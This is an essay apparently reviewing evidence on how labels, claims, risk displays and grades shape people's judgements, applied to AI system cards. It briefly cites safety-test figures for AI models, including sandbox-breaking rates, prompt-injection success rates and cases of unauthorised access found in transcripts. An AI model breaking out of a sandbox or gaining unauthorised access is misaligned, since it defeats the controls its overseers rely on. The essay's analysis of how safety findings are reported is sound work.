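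The eye tracker also showed that when participants with labels were choosing a television to save energy, their fixations on the annual consumption figure lasted 403 milliseconds on average, compared with 316 for the class. The researchers take longer fixations as a sign that information is harder to process. If they are right, the class is easier to use than the figure it replaces, which meets the first requirement for substitution and may help explain why people rely on it.

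The label made no significant difference to what people chose. With the two groups combined, 33% of those who saw the label picked the television with the lowest consumption, compared with 30% of those who didn't. For freezers the shares were 70% and 65%. This is weak evidence that the label is harmless, because a rough calculation from these counts suggests the true effect on television choices could lie anywhere between a fall of 13 percentage points and a rise of 20. The experiment could easily have missed a fall of 10 points, which would matter a good deal for energy policy. The measure was also crude, because a participant who picked the second most economical television counted the same as one who picked the worst.

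People who were trying to save energy found the lowest-consumption freezer 50 times out of 59, but the lowest-consumption television only 24 times out of 59. The energy class may have misled them, but comparing people with and without the label can't settle the question, because everyone saw the class in the table. In an earlier study by the same researchers, which tested judgement more directly, people relied too heavily on a product's class and neglected its actual consumption when they estimated how energy-friendly it was. Even freezers, which people usually think of as heavy users of electricity, seemed energy-friendly when they had an excellent class.

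### Paying for a better letter

Andor, Gerster and Sommer (2017), in *Consumer Inattention, Heuristic Thinking and the Role of Energy Labels*, used a much larger sample, of about 5,000 German households, and a choice that isolated the effect of the energy class. Participants imagined buying one of two refrigerators. One used 153 kWh a year and was rated A++, while the other used 154 kWh, which put it just across the boundary in class A+. The A++ model cost €30 more. Saving 1 kWh a year is worth at most about €4 over a refrigerator's average 14-year life, yet 65% of participants chose the more expensive model.

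A third of the participants also saw the annual running cost, which was €43 for both refrigerators. Seeing this cost lowered the share who chose the better class only from 66% to 61%. Most still chose to pay €30 more for the better class, even though the label showed that it would save them nothing.

Some participants may have assumed that a refrigerator in a better class was also better in other respects, which would be a halo effect. This is less likely because they were asked to assume that the two refrigerators were identical in everything not mentioned. Others may have wanted to show concern for the environment, but Green party supporters were not significantly more willing to pay. People who didn't know the price of electricity were 5 points more likely to choose the better letter, and college graduates were 4.5 points less likely. This fits substitution, which should be more common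 among people who find the calculation hard. However, all the choices were hypothetical.

In another choice, both refrigerators were in the same efficiency class, but one used 40 kWh less and cost €70 more. Showing running costs raised the share of people who chose the more efficient one from 71% to 78%. Andor and colleagues conclude that showing these costs draws attention to consumption and makes people value the class letter less.

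### Running costs as a remedy

In *Exploring the effect of energy labels on consumer shopping decisions* (Jones, Schein and colleagues, 2023), the Behavioural Insights Team tested a new energy label on 3,044 people in the UK. The label replaced the consumption figure with the product's lifetime running cost and average lifespan. Participants chose between two products, one of which was more efficient and more expensive. The new label raised the share choosing the more efficient product by 14 percentage points for light bulbs, 10 for fridge-freezers, 7 for space heaters and 5 for induction hobs.

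These results don't show that running costs cure the energy-efficiency fallacy. In every pair, the product with the better letter also used less electricity, so nobody could make the mistake about size. The new figure also had a weakness of its own. The efficient fridge-freezer cost £625 to buy and £454 to run, or £1,079 in total, while the other cost £350 and £675, or £1,025. The new label therefore moved people towards the fridge-freezer that would cost them £54 more, and the more efficient hob also cost more overall, by £30. Running cost is another partial measure, and Jones and colleagues suspect that some participants took a low one as a sign of better quality in general. (A buyer who cares about emissions might gladly pay the extra £54.)

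The effects in real shops are probably smaller. In an earlier trial in 38 John Lewis department stores, some stores displayed lifetime running costs on a separate sheet. The washer-dryers they sold used 0.7% less energy on average than those sold in the other stores, but washing machines and tumble dryers showed no significant difference. In a wider review, Brocklehurst found that energy cost information significantly raised sales in most but not all studies, and that choice experiments generally found more positive effects than field trials.

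Showing the full total doesn't guarantee that people will use it either. Operate's *Saliency of TCO-information in purchase situations* (2022) describes a simulated web shop in which 61 Danes chose household appliances. About 80% picked products from the top two efficiency classes, but only one person went beyond the class letter and opened the full energy label. Some participants then saw the total cost of ownership, meaning the purchase price plus electricity and water over the product's life. When the product overview included this figure, 84% of people looked at it. On a scale from 1 (cheapest to own) to 8, the products they chose ranked 4.49 on average, compared with 4.75 before. That improvement was too slight to distinguish from chance in such a small sample. Danish news was covering rising energy prices heavily at the time, so interest in efficiency was probably higher than usual.

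### Claims on the front of the package

The letter on an appliance sits close to the consumption figure, but a claim on the front of a food package can affect whether a shopper ever reaches the details. In a US Food and Drug Administration experiment analysed in *The Impact of Health Claims on Consumer Search and Product Evaluation Outcomes* (Roe, Levy and Derby, 1999), shoppers were more likely to stop at the front of the package, without turning to the Nutrition Facts panel, when the front carried a health or nutrient claim. The claims also had a halo effect, as shoppers thought better of the product on health attributes that the claims did not mention. A favourable figure on the first page of a system card could likewise lead some people to stop reading early, though the experiment didn't involve documents anything like as long.

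Many front-of-package claims are numbers that shoppers cannot judge. Yu showed 198 people in the UK two half-gallon cartons of milk at the same price. One carton carried a protein claim of either 96 grams, which is above the average of about 64, or 32 grams, which is below it. 65% of participants chose the carton with the claim when it was 96 grams, and 59% still chose it when it was 32 grams.

The same pattern appeared with other products, and it disappeared or weakened when people had something to compare the number with:

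| Number shown on one of two similar products | Chose that product when the number was high | Chose it when the number was low |
|---|---|---|
| Hours a tumbler keeps drinks cold (8 or 5) | 79% | 74% |
| Saturated fat in bacon (66g or 22g) | 41% | 39% |
| Tumbler rated 8.1 or 4.1, no scale given | 76% | 69% |
| Tumbler rated 8.1 or 4.1 "out of 10" | 76% | 30% |
| Protein in milk, after reading the average | 63% | 46% |
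| Saturated fat in bacon, after reading the average | 25% | 64% |

The bacon result matters most for disclosures about hazards. Printing the saturated fat content on a package with half the usual amount lost customers, because people responded to the words "saturated fat" and hardly at all to the number. Printing it gained customers only among participants who had read the average amount.

People can interpret an unfamiliar rating in a way that fits a good impression. When Yu asked participants what scale they had assumed, most of those who saw 8.1 thought it was out of 10, and most of those who saw 4.1 thought it was out of 5. Both groups were fairly confident in their answers.

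Shoppers might choose milk with a protein figure because they reasonably suppose that companies advertise protein only when their milk has a lot of it. To test this explanation, Yu told some participants that the figures came from a non-profit laboratory that picked products at random, so the presence of a figure gave no information about the milk. Most still chose the carton with a figure, 70% when it was high and 78% when it was low. The effect was stronger among participants who cared about protein, and no weaker among those who took more time or enjoyed thinking hard.

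Reading the average clearly helped in the study on saturated fat. In the study on milk, the change was too small to rule out chance, but the effect was clear in a follow-up study in which participants had to type out the average. A reference value in a long paragraph may therefore do little good.

People may not ignore the size of the number entirely. In five of the six comparisons involving a desirable attribute and no reference value, the better number did slightly better, usually by 5 to 8 points. Yu allows for either very low sensitivity to the number or none. The products in these studies were also nearly identical apart from the claim, so participants had little else to compare. A company choosing between AI models can compare prices and capabilities, so a lone safety figure would probably count for less.

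### Tar figures and the way people smoked

Both the television label and the bacon package carried accurate numbers that careful readers could have used correctly. Cigarette tar figures were worse, because smokers changed their behavior in response to the product.

For about four decades, American tobacco companies could advertise tar and nicotine yields measured by a smoking machine. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, approved the method in 1966. The machine took a two-second puff of 35 millilitres once a minute. Manufacturers of "light" cigarettes put tiny ventilation holes in the filters, so the machine drew in air along with the smoke and recorded less tar.

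People dependent on nicotine tend to seek about the same dose from any cigarette, so, unlike the machine, they took larger or more frequent puffs of the light ones. Many also covered some of the holes with their fingers or lips. If a design halves the tar in each millilitre of smoke and a smoker inhales twice as much smoke, she takes in the same amount of tar. Smokers compensated to different degrees, but their actual tar intake differed much less between brands than the machine figures did.

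The FTC withdrew its guidance in November 2008 because it was concerned that the figures misled consumers who expected proportionately less tar from a lower-rated cigarette. Each smoker's intake depended on how she smoked, which no manufacturer could print on the package, so a better-designed package would not have solved this problem.

### When a part misleads about the whole

A sub-metric is a reasonable guide when it rises and falls with the total. It becomes misleading when something it doesn't measure can move the total the other way. A large television can use less power per square decimetre than a small one but more power overall, and a fridge-freezer that is cheaper to run can cost more overall because of its purchase price. With AI systems, the unmeasured factor is often the amount and kind of use. If a developer halves the attack success rate while the number of attacks quadruples,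 the number of successful attacks doubles.

Attack tests also share a weakness with the tar figures, because people can change their behavior in response to the product. Attackers can look for a weakness that the tests left out, and users may check a model's work less because it scored well. Nobody has measured how much these changes offset a better score, and there is no reason to expect the offset to match that of smokers, who were driven by addiction. But until someone measures the total, even careful readers cannot correct for it.

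Readers are more likely to take one measure for the overall result when that measure is easier to use. This is often the case in system cards, where the overall risk may be a word such as "low" and the sub-metrics are percentages. A journalist can write a headline about the fall in sandbox-breaking with Mythos 5.2 much more easily than one about an overall rating that didn't change. A broad name, such as "Safety Index" for a set of refusal tests, can make the confusion even more likely.

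The mere-presence effect depends on readers having nothing to compare a number with. The sandbox figure for Mythos 5.2 appeared with those for two earlier models, so readers could see that it was comparatively low. Readers are most likely to misjudge a figure that only one developer publishes, on a test that few people know. By analogy with the bacon, if only one developer reports how often its model deceives users, it could lose customers to a competitor that reports nothing, even if its rate is unusually low. A developer that publishes a mediocre score on a test of "robustness" might gain customers. Both predictions extrapolate from supermarket products, but they give developers a reason to print a typical value beside the figure.

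Most of these problems don't apply to some AI figures. If a company has already decided what job a model will do, how many tasks it will get and what safeguards it will have, then a lower failure rate in tests resembling that job means less expected harm from the hazard being tested, as long as the failures are no more severe.

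## How lists, numbers and graphs change the perceived size of a risk

A typical value published beside a safety figure helps readers interpret the figure, but many other findings beside it may lead them to underestimate the total risk. In the dilution effect, people judge a product's total risk to be lower when they learn about its minor risks as well as its major ones. The same risk can also look larger or smaller depending on whether it is presented as a count, a percentage or a graph. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with medicines, invented diseases, toothpaste and investments. None of them used AI disclosures, so the predictions for AI safety reports are inferences.

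### Adding and averaging

Suppose a product has two equally likely risks, one of severity 9 and one of severity 2. Someone who adds the severities gets 11, but someone who averages them gets 5.5, well below the 9 she would have given if she had heard only about the more serious risk. Adding is correct for expected harm, because another hazard can never reduce the total.

People may not give both risks the same weight. A more general averaging rule is:

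judged severity = Σ (weight × severity) ÷ Σ weight

Suppose a reader judges overall risk by averaging a grave risk she rates 9 and a milder one she rates 2. If she gives the graver risk four times the weight, her overall rating is (4 × 9 + 1 × 2) ÷ 5, or 7.6. Giving any weight to the milder risk will always bring her rating below 9.

Psychologists first found dilution with irrelevant information. Scientific American's *How Drug Company Ads Downplay Risks* describes an experiment by Henry Zukier in which people estimated students' grades. They learned that Tim and Tom each studied about 31 hours a week, and also that Tom had three siblings, visited his grandparents every three months and had once been on a blind date. They estimated significantly better grades for Tim.

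Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The unintended consequences of argument dilution in direct-to-consumer drug advertisements*, tested whether relevant but minor information has the same effect. US rules require advertisements for prescription drugs to list frequent side effects as well as serious ones, so dry mouth may appear in the same list as stroke. In their first experiment, 804 Americans listened to a real commercial for the antidepressant Cymbalta. Half heard all 78 seconds, and half heard a version without the three seconds that mentioned nausea, dry mouth and constipation. Everyone then rated the severity of the side effects from 1 to 7. The researchers repeated the comparison with four other drugs:

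| Drug and format | Participants | Severity, major side effects only | Severity, major and minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta, audio commercial | 804 | 5.62 | 5.43 |
| Lunesta, print advertisement | 400 | 4.41 | 4.09 |
| Abilify, one-page fact box | 399 | 5.74 | 5.33 |
| Concerta, advertisement text | 452 | 5.47 | 5.13 |
| Xylopinol (invented), short description | 400 | 5.85 | 5.52 |

The longer list lowered the rating every time. Across these experiments and one more, the average drop was 0.285 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.37. The effect is reliable but small, about a third of a point on the seven-point scale.

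The size of the drop suggests that people give minor side effects less weight than major ones. Xylopinol had four major side effects, including suicidal thoughts and severe liver problems, and two minor ones, headache and dry mouth. Suppose the minor ones alone would have been rated 2 (the experiment did not measure this). A plain average would then be (4 × 5.85 + 2 × 2) ÷ 6, or about 4.6. The rating was 5.52, which fits a weighted average if a minor side effect counts for about a fifth as much as a major one. The Lunesta ratings imply a slightly smaller weight.

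Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because people who heard the full Cymbalta commercial remembered more of the major side effects than people who heard the shortened one (3.2 against 2.8 on average). People who remembered more major side effects gave higher severity ratings if they had heard the shortened version, but the number remembered made almost no difference among those who had heard the full version. Order did not seem to matter much either, since ratings in a separate experiment with 200 people were similar whether the minor side effects came before or after the major ones.

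The participants may not have made a mistake. They could have read "How serious are the side effects?" as a question about the typical side effect, which is milder once dry mouth joins the list. But that would not explain why their ratings of the overall risk of using the drug also fell, by 0.30 to 0.37 points, in the four experiments with written material. It is harder to rule out that they drew an inference from the list. A company that mentions dry mouth seems to be mentioning everything, so a reader may suppose that the grave side effects are very unlikely and were listed only for completeness.

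The effect on what people would buy is less certain. Participants who rated the side effects as milder also tended to find the drug more attractive, and Sivanathan and Kakkar report this as an indirect effect of the longer list. But in the Cymbalta, Lunesta and Xylopinol experiments, the longer list did not significantly change the drug's attractiveness overall. Sivanathan and Kakkar go further in Scientific American, writing that the lower severity ratings made consumers prefer the drug and willing to pay more for it. In Fierce Pharma's *Opposite (side) effect?*, Sivanathan says that the rules have helped the advertisements sell more drugs, though the experiments did not measure sales.

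### Emphasis on the major risks

Sivanathan and Kakkar also tested a remedy that doesn't omit any side effects. Another 204 people read about all six of Xylopinol's side effects, with the major ones in large, bold red type and the minor ones in ordinary black. They rated the severity at 5.84, almost exactly the rating given by people who had read only about the major ones. Under the averaging rule, the emphasis gives the major side effects more weight.

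Red type may also alarm people for reasons unrelated to averaging, and no group saw the major side effects alone in red. Other evidence suggests that prominence has an effect of its own. In *Testimonials and Informational Videos on Branded Prescription Drug Websites*, people who saw more prominent risk information about an acid reflux drug expected its side effects to be more serious. For a blood pressure drug, people who saw less prominent risk information thought the drug would work better, although its benefit had not changed.

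A regulator could instead shorten the list. According to Fierce Pharma, research by the US Food and Drug Administration suggested that people remembered the "serious and actionable" risks better when an advertisement named only those. A shorter list would suit a short safety label better than a system card, because specialists need the minor findings too. A developer could keep the full list in the body of the card and summarize the major findings separately.

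### High and low probabilities together

Dilution also occurs when people know the exact probabilities. Mourali and Yang (2023), in *Misperception of Multiple Risks in Medical Decision-Making*, report eight studies with 5,152 participants in total. People judged a medication with one high-risk and one low-risk side effect to be less risky than one with only the high-risk side effect, and this made them more likely to take the riskier medication.

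*Subtractive Risk Judgments in Health and Medical Care Decisions*, by Mourali and Yang, describes an experiment with 295 Americans. One group read that a medication carried a 30% chance of abdominal cramps. A second group read about the same cramps and a 1% chance of blurry vision, and a third group read about the same cramps and a 35% chance of blurry vision. If the side effects are independent, the chance of at least one is 30%, 30.7% and 54.5%, respectively. The second medication is slightly riskier than the first, but people tend to judge such a combination as safer.

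Mourali and Yang think that people turn the percentages into categories. A 30% chance becomes "high" and a 1% chance becomes "low", and the two average out to something in between. They draw on fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people remember both an exact number and its gist, and use the gist when they can. The effect disappeared when the task made people rely on exact probabilities, and also when one side effect was extremely likely.

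A graph can help people add risks together. In an experiment with 664 people, participants saw the risks of one or two side effects as either numbers or bar graphs. One of the graphs for two side effects emphasised that the risks add up, as a stacked bar does, and the misjudgement disappeared with this kind of graph. However, a stacked bar can overstate the chance of having at least one side effect. Stacking a 30% chance and a 35% chance gives 65%, but if the side effects occur independently, the chance of at least one is 54.5%, because some patients get both. The stacked total does correctly give the expected number of side effects, which is 0.65 per patient.

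Graphs that combine several risks can also be harder to read. *Using Separate Single-Outcome Risk Presentations Instead of Integrated Multioutcome Formats Improves Comprehension* (Wallace, Weissler and colleagues, 2024) found that people understood the risks of different outcomes better when each had its own display. A safety report might therefore need separate displays for the individual hazards and a stacked one for the total. Even people who understand that risks add up may not act on it. In two experiments in *Putting Knowledge into Practice*, people who were told that combining two drugs raised the probability of side effects saw more risk but did not adjust the doses.

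### One risk with several causes

Giving a separate probability for each cause of a risk can make the whole risk seem smaller. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, told 390 people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching a certain infection from a flea bite. Some then read about seven kinds of flea that could transmit it. Others read about the same seven with a probability for each, such as 8%, adding up to 58%. Everyone had seen the total, but those who also saw the separate probabilities judged the infection less likely.

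In most earlier research, a list of causes without numbers made an outcome seem more likely, perhaps because each cause gave people another reason to think it could happen. Adding a small probability to each cause can make the outcome seem less likely, and Karmarkar and Kupor suggest this is because small probabilities make people think of reasons why it is unlikely. If this applies to AI, a developer who divides the chance of a severe incident into eight routes, each well under 1%, may lead readers to underestimate the total, even if it is printed on the same page.

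### What a long list might do to a grave finding

Suppose a system card contains one serious finding, which readers would rate 6 out of 7 for risk if they saw it alone, and ten minor findings, which they would rate 2 each. If readers average the findings and give each minor one a fifth of the weight of the serious one, their overall rating is (6 + 10 × 0.2 × 2) ÷ (1 + 10 × 0.2), or about 3.3. Adding the minor findings would nearly halve the perceived risk while slightly raising the actual risk.

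The actual drop would probably be smaller, because this calculation applies a weight from a list with two minor items to a list with ten, and readers may well skim the later ones. Evidence that a model can help someone build a biological weapon may also resist dilution, as the exceedingly likely side effect did in the medical studies. Developers who assess each severe hazard against its own threshold are better protected, because they don't have to average the hazards. Dilution is most likely to mislead people who form one impression from the whole list, such as customers and journalists.

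Disclosing minor findings could also harm a developer. *Explanations for side effect aversion in preventive medical treatment decisions* (2009) examined why many laypeople react so strongly to side effects that they may refuse medical treatments that would benefit them. Averaging is consistent with this reaction, because a minor side effect makes a treatment with no other side effects look worse, although it can make a treatment with a grave side effect look better. By the same logic, a developer with only trivial problems could lose some goodwill by listing them, while a developer with one grave problem could gain some by listing trivial ones too.

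### People harmed and people exposed

Experiments with graphs suggest that people have difficulty judging even single risks, although Mourali said in a University of Calgary article (2022) that people are "pretty good at judging single risks" and go wrong when they combine them. Researchers in this field call the number of people harmed the foreground and the number exposed to the risk the background. If 30 of 5,000 people get gum disease, the foreground is 30 and the background is 5,000.

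Stone, Sieck and colleagues (2003), in *Foreground:background salience*, used this example in two experiments with American students. A standard toothpaste cost $2.29, and 30 out of 5,000 users would develop serious gum disease. An improved toothpaste cut this to 15 out of 5,000, and the students stated how much they would pay for it. Every student learned that there were 5,000 users, but the display of the risk varied:

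| Display | Average price, 269 students | Average price, 414 students |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | $3.39 | $3.23 |
| Graph of the people harmed | $3.60 (asterisks) | $3.94 (bars) |
| Graph of the people harmed and everyone exposed | $2.99 (pie charts) | $3.12 (stacked bars) |

Students offered the most when the graph showed only the people harmed. They offered more with asterisks than with numbers, though that difference could have been chance (p = 0.09), and clearly more with bars than with numbers. Misreading the slices of a pie chart cannot explain the whole pattern, because the graphs in the second experiment also had the numbers printed on them. None of these prices is wrong, since the improved toothpaste halves the risk but lowers it by only 0.3 percentage points.

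Stone and colleagues suggested that a graph of the people harmed draws attention away from everyone else, but acknowledged that they had not tested this directly. In *Salience Versus Proportional Reasoning*, Stone, Reeder and colleagues (2018) compared this explanation with the idea that people need to see the proportion. When they used colour and bold type to make the number of people exposed stand out, participants were no less eager to avoid the risk. In another experiment, they varied the format of each number separately, using either numerals or a graph. Participants judged the probability to be smaller when both numbers were in the same format, which makes the proportion easier to see. Graphing the number of people exposed also had some effect by itself, so salience probably matters too.

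In Hilchey and colleagues' experiment, bright text strongly affected which credit cards people chose, but it marked one of two competing features. A denominator, such as the number of tests in an AI report, is useful only in relation to its numerator, the number of failures. This suggests that printing the number of tests in bold would achieve little. The developer should present both numbers in the same form, either as two figures side by side or as one graph of all the tests.

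### Small risks and large ones

These studies mostly used risks below 10%. Okan, Stone and colleagues (2020), in *Probability Size Matters*, tested a much wider range. They asked 1,810 Americans to imagine living in an area with an invented disease called Slibitis, which infected between 1 and 400 out of every 1,000 people. Half saw a black circle for each infected person, and half also saw white circles for everybody else. Both groups could read in the title that 1,000 people were at risk. They then rated the risk from 1 to 7 with the graph out of sight:

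| Chance of infection | Graph of infected people only | Graph of all 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.36 | 2.03 |
| 1% | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| 10% | 3.86 | 2.99 |
| 20% | 4.31 | 3.22 |
| 40% | 4.27 | 3.94 |

People who saw a risk of 1 in 1,000 shown as a single black circle rated it higher than people who saw a risk of 100 in 1,000 shown on a graph with all 1,000 circles. Leaving out the other circles also made it harder to tell small risks from large ones. The average rating rose by only 0.9 points from the smallest risk to the largest, compared with 1.9 points when the graph showed all the circles.

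The difference between the graphs shrank as the risk grew, though it was still significant at 40%. The graph of infected people alone also made participants keener on vaccination and public spending when the risk was 0.1% or 1%, but not when it was 10% or more.

A lone circle may have puzzled some participants, so Okan and colleagues used stick figures in a second experiment, with 1,931 people. At a risk of 0.5%, the graph without a background still raised the perceived risk by about one point. People who saw it also remembered the size of the risks less accurately. The experiment included one vaccine that cut the risk by 80% and another that cut it by 20%. The choice of graph affected people's interest in the more effective vaccine when the risk was 10% or less, but had little or no effect on their interest in the other.

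Many AI safety figures, such as the 0.43% success rate for single prompt injection attempts against Mythos Preview, fall in the range where the choice of graph mattered most. But a percentage already includes the background, so these findings apply more directly to counts of incidents. For example, Anthropic's two scans of transcripts for unauthorised access found three and four cases. A chart of these counts would show two bars of similar height, although the rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500. The experiments suggest that readers would overestimate both risks and miss most of the difference between them, even if the caption gave the number of transcripts.

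### Percentages and dollars

Units can also change the perceived size of a risk. Nelson and Rupar (2015), in *Numerical Formats within Risk Disclosures and the Moderating Effect of Investors' Concerns*, gave investors accounting disclosures that described the same outcomes in dollars or in percentages. Investors saw more risk when they read the dollar amounts. In a hypothetical case, a possible loss of $1.5 million on a $50 million investment would look worse than a possible loss of 3%.

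Psychologists have found a similar pattern, called ratio bias or denominator neglect, with other quantities. *Frequency or total number* explains that even people who understand that a proportion depends on two numbers tend to pay less attention to the denominator. A large number of dollars may have much the same effect as a large number of victims.

Nelson and Rupar found that the effect of presenting figures in dollars was weaker when investors knew that managers could choose the format and had enough mental capacity to think about what that implied. Knowing about the choice was not enough by itself. A journalist with an hour to cover a model's release may know that the developer chose the figures and still have no time to convert them.

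A developer could report that an agent fails at 0.3% of its tasks or that it would fail at 6,000 of a customer's 2 million tasks. The second version would probably cause more alarm. It is also closer to the total risk, because it includes how often the customer uses the agent. The most informative version gives all three numbers, so that customers with other workloads can estimate their own expected failures.

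### The number of trials and the margin of error

Readers can't tell how precise a percentage is without knowing the number of trials. If a model fails 3 of 100 independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate runs from about 1% to 8%. If it fails 30 of 1,000, the interval runs from about 2% to 4%. Both results appear as "3%" in a headline. If a competitor's model has a precisely measured failure rate of 5%, a reader could reasonably conclude that the competitor's model is worse based on the 1,000-trial result, but not based on the 100-trial result.

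Stating the uncertainty would prevent this mistake, but it might also change how much people trust the figure. The Slibitis experiments show only that trust can depend on the display. Participants rated how much they would trust information in a graph like the one they had seen. For a 1% risk in the first experiment, the graph of all 1,000 people averaged 5.13 out of 7, and the graph of infected people only averaged 4.25. The gap was much smaller with stick figures, which averaged 5.45 and 5.14.

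Okan and colleagues did not vary whether a figure came with a margin of error, so their results don't show whether printing one would make readers trust a developer more or less. Readers might take "3%, with a range from 1% to 8%" as a sign of honesty or of too little testing. The effect may also depend on whether competitors print ranges, since the only company to print one could seem less sure of its model than companies whose results are just as imprecise.

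## What letter grades, stars and rankings do to readers and producers

A letter grade usually hides the margin of error that a percentage can show. Grades, stars and rankings are among the shortest disclosure formats, and readers use them to compare products at a glance. They also give producers a target. The best evidence on both effects comes from studies of investment funds, colleges, restaurants and nursing homes. None of these studies covered AI systems, so any lesson for AI disclosures is an inference.

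### How a grade is made

A rating body usually calculates a weighted index, then uses thresholds to divide the scale into bands and assigns a letter to each. In the table below, three invented AI systems have scores out of 100 on three tests. A score of 90 or more earns an A, and a score from 80 to below 90 earns a B.

| | System P | System Q | System R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to prompt injection | 92 | 90 | 80 |
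| Refusal to help with biological weapons | 90 | 92 | 82 |
| Protection of private data | 86 | 85 | 78 |
| Score with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 90.2 (A) | 89.6 (B) | 80.2 (B) |
| Score with weights of 30%, 50% and 20% | 89.8 (B) | 90.0 (A) | 80.6 (B) |

With the first set of weights, P and Q are 0.6 points apart but get different letters, while Q and R are 9.4 points apart and get the same one. If each score has a margin of error of one point, chance may have decided which system got the A. With the second set of weights, biological weapons count for more than prompt injection, and P and Q swap letters although no test result has changed.

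A ranking doesn't group systems into bands as letter grades and stars do, but it also hides how far apart they are. The system in second place may be almost as good as the first or far worse.

### Morningstar's globes

On 1 March 2016 the investment research firm Morningstar began rating more than 20,000 mutual funds for sustainability. It gave each fund between one and five globes, depending on how the companies in its portfolio scored on environmental, social and governance issues compared with those in similar funds. The company scores and the funds' holdings were already public, so the globes only made existing information much easier to see and use.

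Hartzmark and Sussman (2019), in *Do Investors Value Sustainability?*, estimated that the ratings brought more than $24 billion into five-globe funds and took more than $12 billion out of one-globe funds. Before the launch, the two groups had attracted money at similar rates. In the 11 months after it, the flows differed sharply at the two ends of the scale and hardly at all in the middle:

| Globes | Rank among similar funds | Monthly flow compared with three-globe funds, as a share of fund size |
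|---|---|---|
| 5 | Top 10% | +0.30% |
| 4 | Next 22.5% | No clear difference |
| 3 | Middle 35% | – |
| 2 | Next 22.5% | No clear difference |
| 1 | Bottom 10% | −0.44% |

Each fund's page also showed its percentile rank and its raw sustainability score in smaller type. Investors largely ignored both figures, neither of which had a significant effect on flows, whether or not Hartzmark and Sussman took the globes into account. In June 2016, Morningstar ranked 265 funds that invested in emerging markets and gave five globes to the top 26. The 26th fund got the same grade as the first, while the 27th, probably almost identical to the 26th, got four globes. Across all categories, monthly flows into funds just below the five-globe cut-off were lower than flows into funds just above it, by about 0.6% of fund size. Falling from two globes to one reduced monthly flows by about 0.4% of fund size.

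Some investors did use the percentiles. Funds in the worst three percentiles lost about 0.5% more per month than other one-globe funds. But this too was a reaction to an extreme, and investors who only wanted to avoid the very worst funds would have had little use for the percentiles in between.

Professional investors may rely on the simple grade as much as others do. Flows into institutional share classes, which typically require an investment of more than $100,000, responded to the globes about as much as other flows did, though some of this money may belong to ordinary people saving for retirement. Publicity around the launch also added to the effect, which Hartzmark and Sussman expect to be smaller in the long run.

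The globes also had a halo effect. In an experiment, 269 business students and 576 online participants saw three similar funds with randomly assigned globes. Both groups expected the five-globe fund to earn more and be less risky than the one-globe fund. The students put $108 more of a $1,000 budget into the five-globe fund, and their expectations about returns and risk accounted for slightly over half of the difference. In the real market, five-globe funds did no better than one-globe funds over the 11 months and may have done worse, though that is a short time to judge returns.

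### The same college data, with and without ranks

The magazine U.S. News & World Report has published information on American colleges both in order of rank and alphabetically. Luca and Smith (2013), in *Salience in Quality Disclosure*, used this difference to test whether applicants respond to the information or to the rank. When the magazine printed ranks, moving up one place brought a college about 1% more applications. When it listed colleges alphabetically, a college's underlying rank had no effect on applications, even though readers had data on quality and an explanation of the ranking method.

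Luca and Smith conclude that salience strongly affects demand, even for a purchase as large as a college education. Applicants may also have had good reason to care about a printed rank, since employers and other students can see it and it may add prestige to a degree that an uncalculated rank cannot. A company choosing an AI model could likewise care about a published ranking if its customers are likely to look at it. Either way, a developer that puts every sub-metric in a system card may influence few buyers until someone turns the results into a ranking.

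### Hygiene cards in restaurant windows

If people use grades and ignore the details, a well-designed grade could do more for public safety than a thorough report. For years, the best-known evidence for this came from Los Angeles County. In November 1997 a local television station used hidden cameras to show dirty restaurant kitchens. Within two months the county began issuing hygiene cards to display in restaurant windows. Inspectors started from 100 points and took off 5 for food at the wrong temperature, 3 for evidence of cockroaches and 2 for a working but dirty toilet. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C, while a restaurant below 70 got a card showing its score.

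Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, reported three effects:

- Inspection scores rose by 4.4 points, or about 5%, where restaurants had to display the card.
- Restaurant revenue began to depend on hygiene. Before the cards, it had not responded to inspection scores. Where display was mandatory, revenue then rose by 5.7% for restaurants with an A and 0.7% for those with a B, and fell by 1% for those with a C.
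- Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%.

Jin and Leslie used the fall in hospital admissions to argue that kitchens really had become cleaner. Higher scores alone couldn't show this, because inspectors might have become more generous once a low score could drive away a restaurant's customers.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, showed that this fall probably had another cause. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues used hospital records going back to 1983 and salmonella reports going back to 1964. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, caused mainly by contaminated eggs, had hit Southern California but not the north in the mid-1990s. Illness in Los Angeles was therefore already falling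 from an unusual peak when the grade cards were introduced. In neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, the salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles.

Ho and colleagues also applied the original method to the other Southern California counties, as if they had introduced cards in 1998. None had changed its grading policy at the time, but the researchers found much the same apparent effect there. When they corrected the method and compared Los Angeles with those counties, the effect of the cards disappeared.

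In a reply in the same journal, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California, but accepted that the fall was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California alone. They suggested that the Los Angeles cards might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this implausible. The supposed effect appeared across all of Southern California, an area of more than 55,000 square miles, in the first quarter of 1998. By Jin and Leslie's count, restaurants in Los Angeles had no card to display for about 85% of that quarter.

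The revenue result is the most secure of the three. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine it or the rise in scores, but without the hospital data it is hard to say how much of that rise came from cleaner kitchens rather than more generous grading. According to the Transparency Policy Project, Ho's *Fudging the nudge* found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. The Los Angeles cards clearly affected where people spent their money, but it is uncertain whether they prevented any illness.

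The finding on illness was nevertheless influential. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have adopted restaurant grades since Jin and Leslie's study, and officials or commentators cited the finding in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

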